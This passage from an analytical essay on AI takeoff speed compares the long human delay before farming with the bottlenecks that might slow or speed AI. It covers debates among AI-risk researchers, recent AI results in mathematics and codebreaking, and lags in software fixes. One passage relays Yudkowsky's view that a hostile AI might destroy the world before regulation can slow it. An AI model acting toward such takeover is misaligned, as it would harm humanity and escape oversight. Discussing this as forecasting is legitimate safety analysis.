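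The lag gives this reply some support. People in the Middle Stone Age were not trying to found cities, and foragers who knew that seeds grow into plants may have had good reasons not to farm. Companies are already looking for ways to use AI, so lack of interest is less likely to cause a long delay.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had shown only that AI's path could differ from evolution's. This does not show that the path will be smooth, because smoothness depends on how abilities respond to changes in design, and nobody has derived that relationship.

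Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that Christiano's reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Ngo put the probability of the first at 50% and the second at 30%, so the chance that both hold is 15% if they are independent. But he considered the argument speculative and only a small part of what matters, so it moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

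Ngo doubts the first condition because culture may be of little use until a species is already good at copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners keeps the skill for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) steps. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles this from 10 steps to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. A steady improvement in copying could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, even if evolution had favored culture all along. In that case, AI could also improve suddenly, even if its developers' efforts were constant.

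On the second condition, Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*, though nearly all advanced AI is now based on them. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimpanzee. If researchers overlook an idea for years, it could have a larger effect when they find it, because they will have much more computing power to use it with.

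A reader objected that developers' cleverness matters less than what they select for. Clumsy developers who always kept the more useful system would still make fairly steady progress. The objection is sound for improvements that come in small pieces, but not for valuable ideas that are useless until complete. We can't tell from the chimpanzee case which kind AI's remaining improvements are.

### Learning across generations

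In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human origins should play no part in forecasts of a "sharp left turn", a sudden, broad jump in an AI's abilities. Pope thinks people made such a jump because they got around a barrier that AI doesn't face.

When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Its genes carry only the slow results of natural selection. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. People found a way to pass on some of what they learn. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

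AI developers have no comparable untapped source of progress. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, whereas evolution in effect trained billions of small ones and discarded them. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier work would speed up development only modestly.

The lag suggests that something about the human jump is still unexplained, although Pope writes, "I don't think there's anything else to explain here." According to Paige and Perreault's study of stone tools, people were building on inherited knowledge by about 600,000 years ago. If passing on knowledge were enough to make culture 100,000 times faster than evolution, farming should not have taken hundreds of thousands of years more. Pope's estimate also leaves out forgetting. If people lost skills almost as fast as they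 gained them, as the disappearing African industries suggest, the net advance could have been close to zero for very long periods.

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, disputes the biological premise, pointing out that many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a movement and when it sees another make it, which could allow a great deal of copying. If passing on information outside the genes was so valuable and animals could already do it, it is odd that they gained so little from it. Kulveit suggests that the main event may have been the start of culture as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and compete. He illustrates this with an imaginary spell that gives a great advantage to anyone who recites 128 bits correctly.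 A species could have been able to transmit those bits for ages without ever coming across them.

A reader replied that a beaver's dam doesn't teach other beavers anything, and that imitation can't convey why a method works. That weakens the examples, but Kulveit's main point still holds. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human jump, and archaeologists are still arguing over the roles of population, climate and ideas. But the same uncertainty also prevents anyone from using the jump as evidence for a fast AI takeoff. Kulveit says only that it leaves a sudden change possible.

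Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen for reasons specific to AI. AI systems could do more and more of the research that improves AI, or they could gather their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to test in advance.

### Byrnes on what could slow a takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope describes only part of how knowledge grows. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he divides the process into producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Language models already shared ideas well, but he thought the models available at the time hardly combined all three parts. A system that did could go far beyond existing knowledge without human help.

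Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, cannot think of a bottleneck that would let early systems of this kind do impressive work but keep them from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of effort. Believers in a smooth takeoff often argue that developers will have added any easy ingredient early, so something else must be the limit. Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient, and that something has to be the actual bottleneck.

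Early *Homo sapiens* were limited in this way. They painted caves and crossed the sea to Australia, yet something kept them from farming for tens of thousands of years more. Such bottlenecks can evidently exist, and people living under one might not have been able to identify it either, but this doesn't establish whether AI will face one.

Byrnes expects AI that learns more like a brain, rather than language models, to become superhuman across the board. Once such an AI showed any promise, he thinks it might need at most 30 person-years of further research, and zero to two calendar years, to surpass people. *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes bases his estimates on his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core. His main evidence is that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

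The lag weakens human achievement as evidence of what AI could do, because the brain needed so much time and so many people to produce it. Byrnes tells a story about a demigod named Ev, who designs people 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone and is astonished when she returns in 2025. If she had returned after 85,000 years, she would have found foragers. What a brain design achieves depends heavily on what earlier generations have passed down, and AI would inherit far more than those first people did.

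### Which bottlenecks apply to AI

The limits that may have held people back apply to AI very unevenly.

| What may have limited early people | Does it limit AI? | What may limit AI instead |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to learn from | Hardly, since anyone with the files can run more copies | Chips and electricity |
| Skills lost between generations | Not once someone has saved the model | Getting new lessons into the model |
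| Little knowledge to start from | No, AI learns from human records | Facts that only new experiments can supply |
| An unstable climate | No | A reliable power supply |
| Missing institutions | Markets and laws already exist, though they can also cause delay | Human review and permission |
| No reason to want the result | Much less, since companies look for uses | Whether customers want more of it |

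Copying an AI avoids the imperfect learning at the center of Henrich's model of skill loss, because a copied file is identical to the original and even one copy can preserve everything. But variation among Henrich's learners also let a few of them surpass their teachers, and identical copies vary less. In the experiment on virtual medicines, fully connected groups settled on one recipe and missed better ones, and a million copies of the same AI might do something similar.

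The argument about transmission carries over to AI only in part. AI starts with knowledge that people took hundreds of thousands of years to gather. But Kulveit noted that if you explained something new to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, it would not remember it in your next conversation. Developers can store notes or train the model further, so this forgetting is a much weaker barrier than death was for early people. Still, a million copies learning different things don't automatically become one system that knows them all.

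How much chips matter depends on what kind of AI people build. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn and run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card. If so, neither chips nor electricity would limit it much. The guess depends on disputed estimates of how much the brain computes, and nobody has built such a system. Today's leading models need whole data centers, and more copies require more of them.

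How much the need for experiments would limit AI is harder to judge. Pope treats the need for new data as a likely limit, since nobody can learn how a drug affects patients without giving it to some. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes answers that good theorists choose better experiments and learn more from each one, and that much published data has never been properly analyzed. Both are probably right, because better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed but can't make cells grow or bridges age faster.

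Renfrew thought people had to invent property and shared measures of value before cities could develop. AI companies can already rely on contracts, money and courts, but having to satisfy regulators, customers and employees can slow them down. Yudkowsky accepts that this will delay ordinary products. He has suggested that AI might destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car, because cars need government approval and a hostile AI does not. On his view, human review would slow the useful effects of AI but not the most dangerous ones.

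### Quick use in mathematics and codebreaking

The clearest recent cases of AI turning an ability into results almost at once are in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems that mattered to specialists. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computation at OpenAI's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same AI model, which also rewrote each argument in a form a computer could check.

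In October the company posted 722 papers, in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. They took an average of about three hours of computation at the level of the company's ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or substantially advanced about 9% of the problems it attempted.

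Another small example of unused capacity is an AI proof that people could have found but never did. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American, suggests that experts spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation sustains itself. He also notes that most of the prompt for the proof served to make the model put in enough effort. Both the mathematicians and the model apparently had more ability than they were using, and a page of instructions was enough to get the model to use more of it.

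Codebreakers made similarly quick use of AI that fall. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) describes how an engineer, Carter Church, used an OpenAI model to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. Some of those ciphers had gone unsolved for centuries.

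### Delays in software

Programming shows a different pattern, although AI is very good at it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a release requires coding and then other work, such as testing and deciding what to build. If coding takes a share *c* of the total time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

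1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 if *c* is about 36%. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, because the other work would take as long as before. The calculation is only an illustration, because the 180% figure is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have gone into projects that nobody meant to release.

Security flaws have piled up in much the same way. Anthropic keeps a public record of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. A count on one date exaggerates the problem somewhat, since maintainers had only just heard about the newest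 flaws.

Delay isn't inevitable even here. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). But Microsoft controls its own code and pays people to repair it, whereas volunteers maintain much other widely used software.

### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

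Problems differ in how easily people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes notes that software such as Lean can check a formal proof with complete reliability, so an AI can practice against it without limit. No such checker exists for law, business or military strategy. The solution to a cipher can be checked almost as reliably as a proof, since a wrong solution to a long message will rarely produce readable text.

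Checking mathematical results can still take time. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer could check, and experts had to read the rest. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

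Easy checking can't fully explain the quick cases. A programmer can often confirm a security flaw in minutes by making the software fail, but somebody still has to write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. A proof or a deciphered letter is finished when it is correct, and nobody else has to change anything. The quick cases are therefore mostly ones where a single person can start, check and finish the work.

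Early human history may have had a similar division. One person could pierce a shell and wear it, while a farming village needed seed, storage, several good harvests and neighbors who respected a claim to the field. Ornaments came more than 100,000 years before farming. The parallel is loose, since climate alone could explain much of that gap, but it suggests that AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly it will change medicine or construction.

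The quick cases are also a favorable sample. People notice the ciphers AI breaks and the proofs it finds, and more than 90% of the problems OpenAI tried are missing from its published results. The discoveries came quickly, but discovery is only the first part of use, and a new proof may take years to influence other mathematics or engineering.

### Calendar time and a faster optimizer

The 189,000-year wait for farming may mean little for a system that thinks much faster than people do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Yudkowsky imagining minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would live through the roughly 2,400 years between Socrates and the computing pioneer Alan Turing in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky was arguing that such minds would not need the year and a half that human engineers took to double the number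 of transistors on a chip. At the same speed, the wait for farming would shrink to about ten weeks.

That holds only if thinking was what took the time. Alexander notes that at such speeds, other inputs would realistically set the pace. If an original wait of *L* years includes a share *f* that faster thinking can't shorten, a mind that runs *s* times as fast waits

*L* × [(1 − *f*)/*s* + *f*]

The table applies this to the delay of about 40 years between the first electric motors in factories and the large gains in productivity.

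| Share that thinking can't shorten | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 15 days | 21 minutes |
| 10% | 7.6 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Half | 22 years | 20 years | 20 years |

As the rest of the work speeds up, even a small fixed share, *f*, comes to account for nearly the whole wait, and extra speed then makes hardly any difference. In the factories, that share included building power stations and waiting for old machinery to wear out. AI could shorten some of this by designing simpler power stations or controlling robots that build them, so *f* need not stay the same.

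Whether the inference carries over to AI depends heavily on what caused the human lag. If early people were waiting for knowledge to accumulate, faster thinking and inherited knowledge would both shorten the wait. In the model of self-reinforcing invention, where the wait is 1/(*kT*₀), a population that started with 32 times as many techniques and invented 1,000 times as fast would have waited about six years instead of 200,000. If early people were waiting for the ice age to end, faster thinking would have barely shortened the wait.

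The number of rounds of trial and correction a task needs, and the time each round takes, are a better measure than years. A proof checker can finish a round in seconds, but a farmer gets one harvest a year, and a drug trial may take several years. An AI that needs few rounds, or can run thousands of them at once, may do in months what took people centuries. An AI that has to wait for each result before it can plan the next test can work only as fast as the tests run.

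People could also deliberately lengthen the rounds by requiring a review of each new system before anyone builds the next. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects such reviews to gain months at best, because he thinks a powerful new kind of AI would need so little hardware and research that other groups would soon catch up. Reviews could gain much more time if advanced AI continues to need large data centers, which take years to build and are hard to hide.
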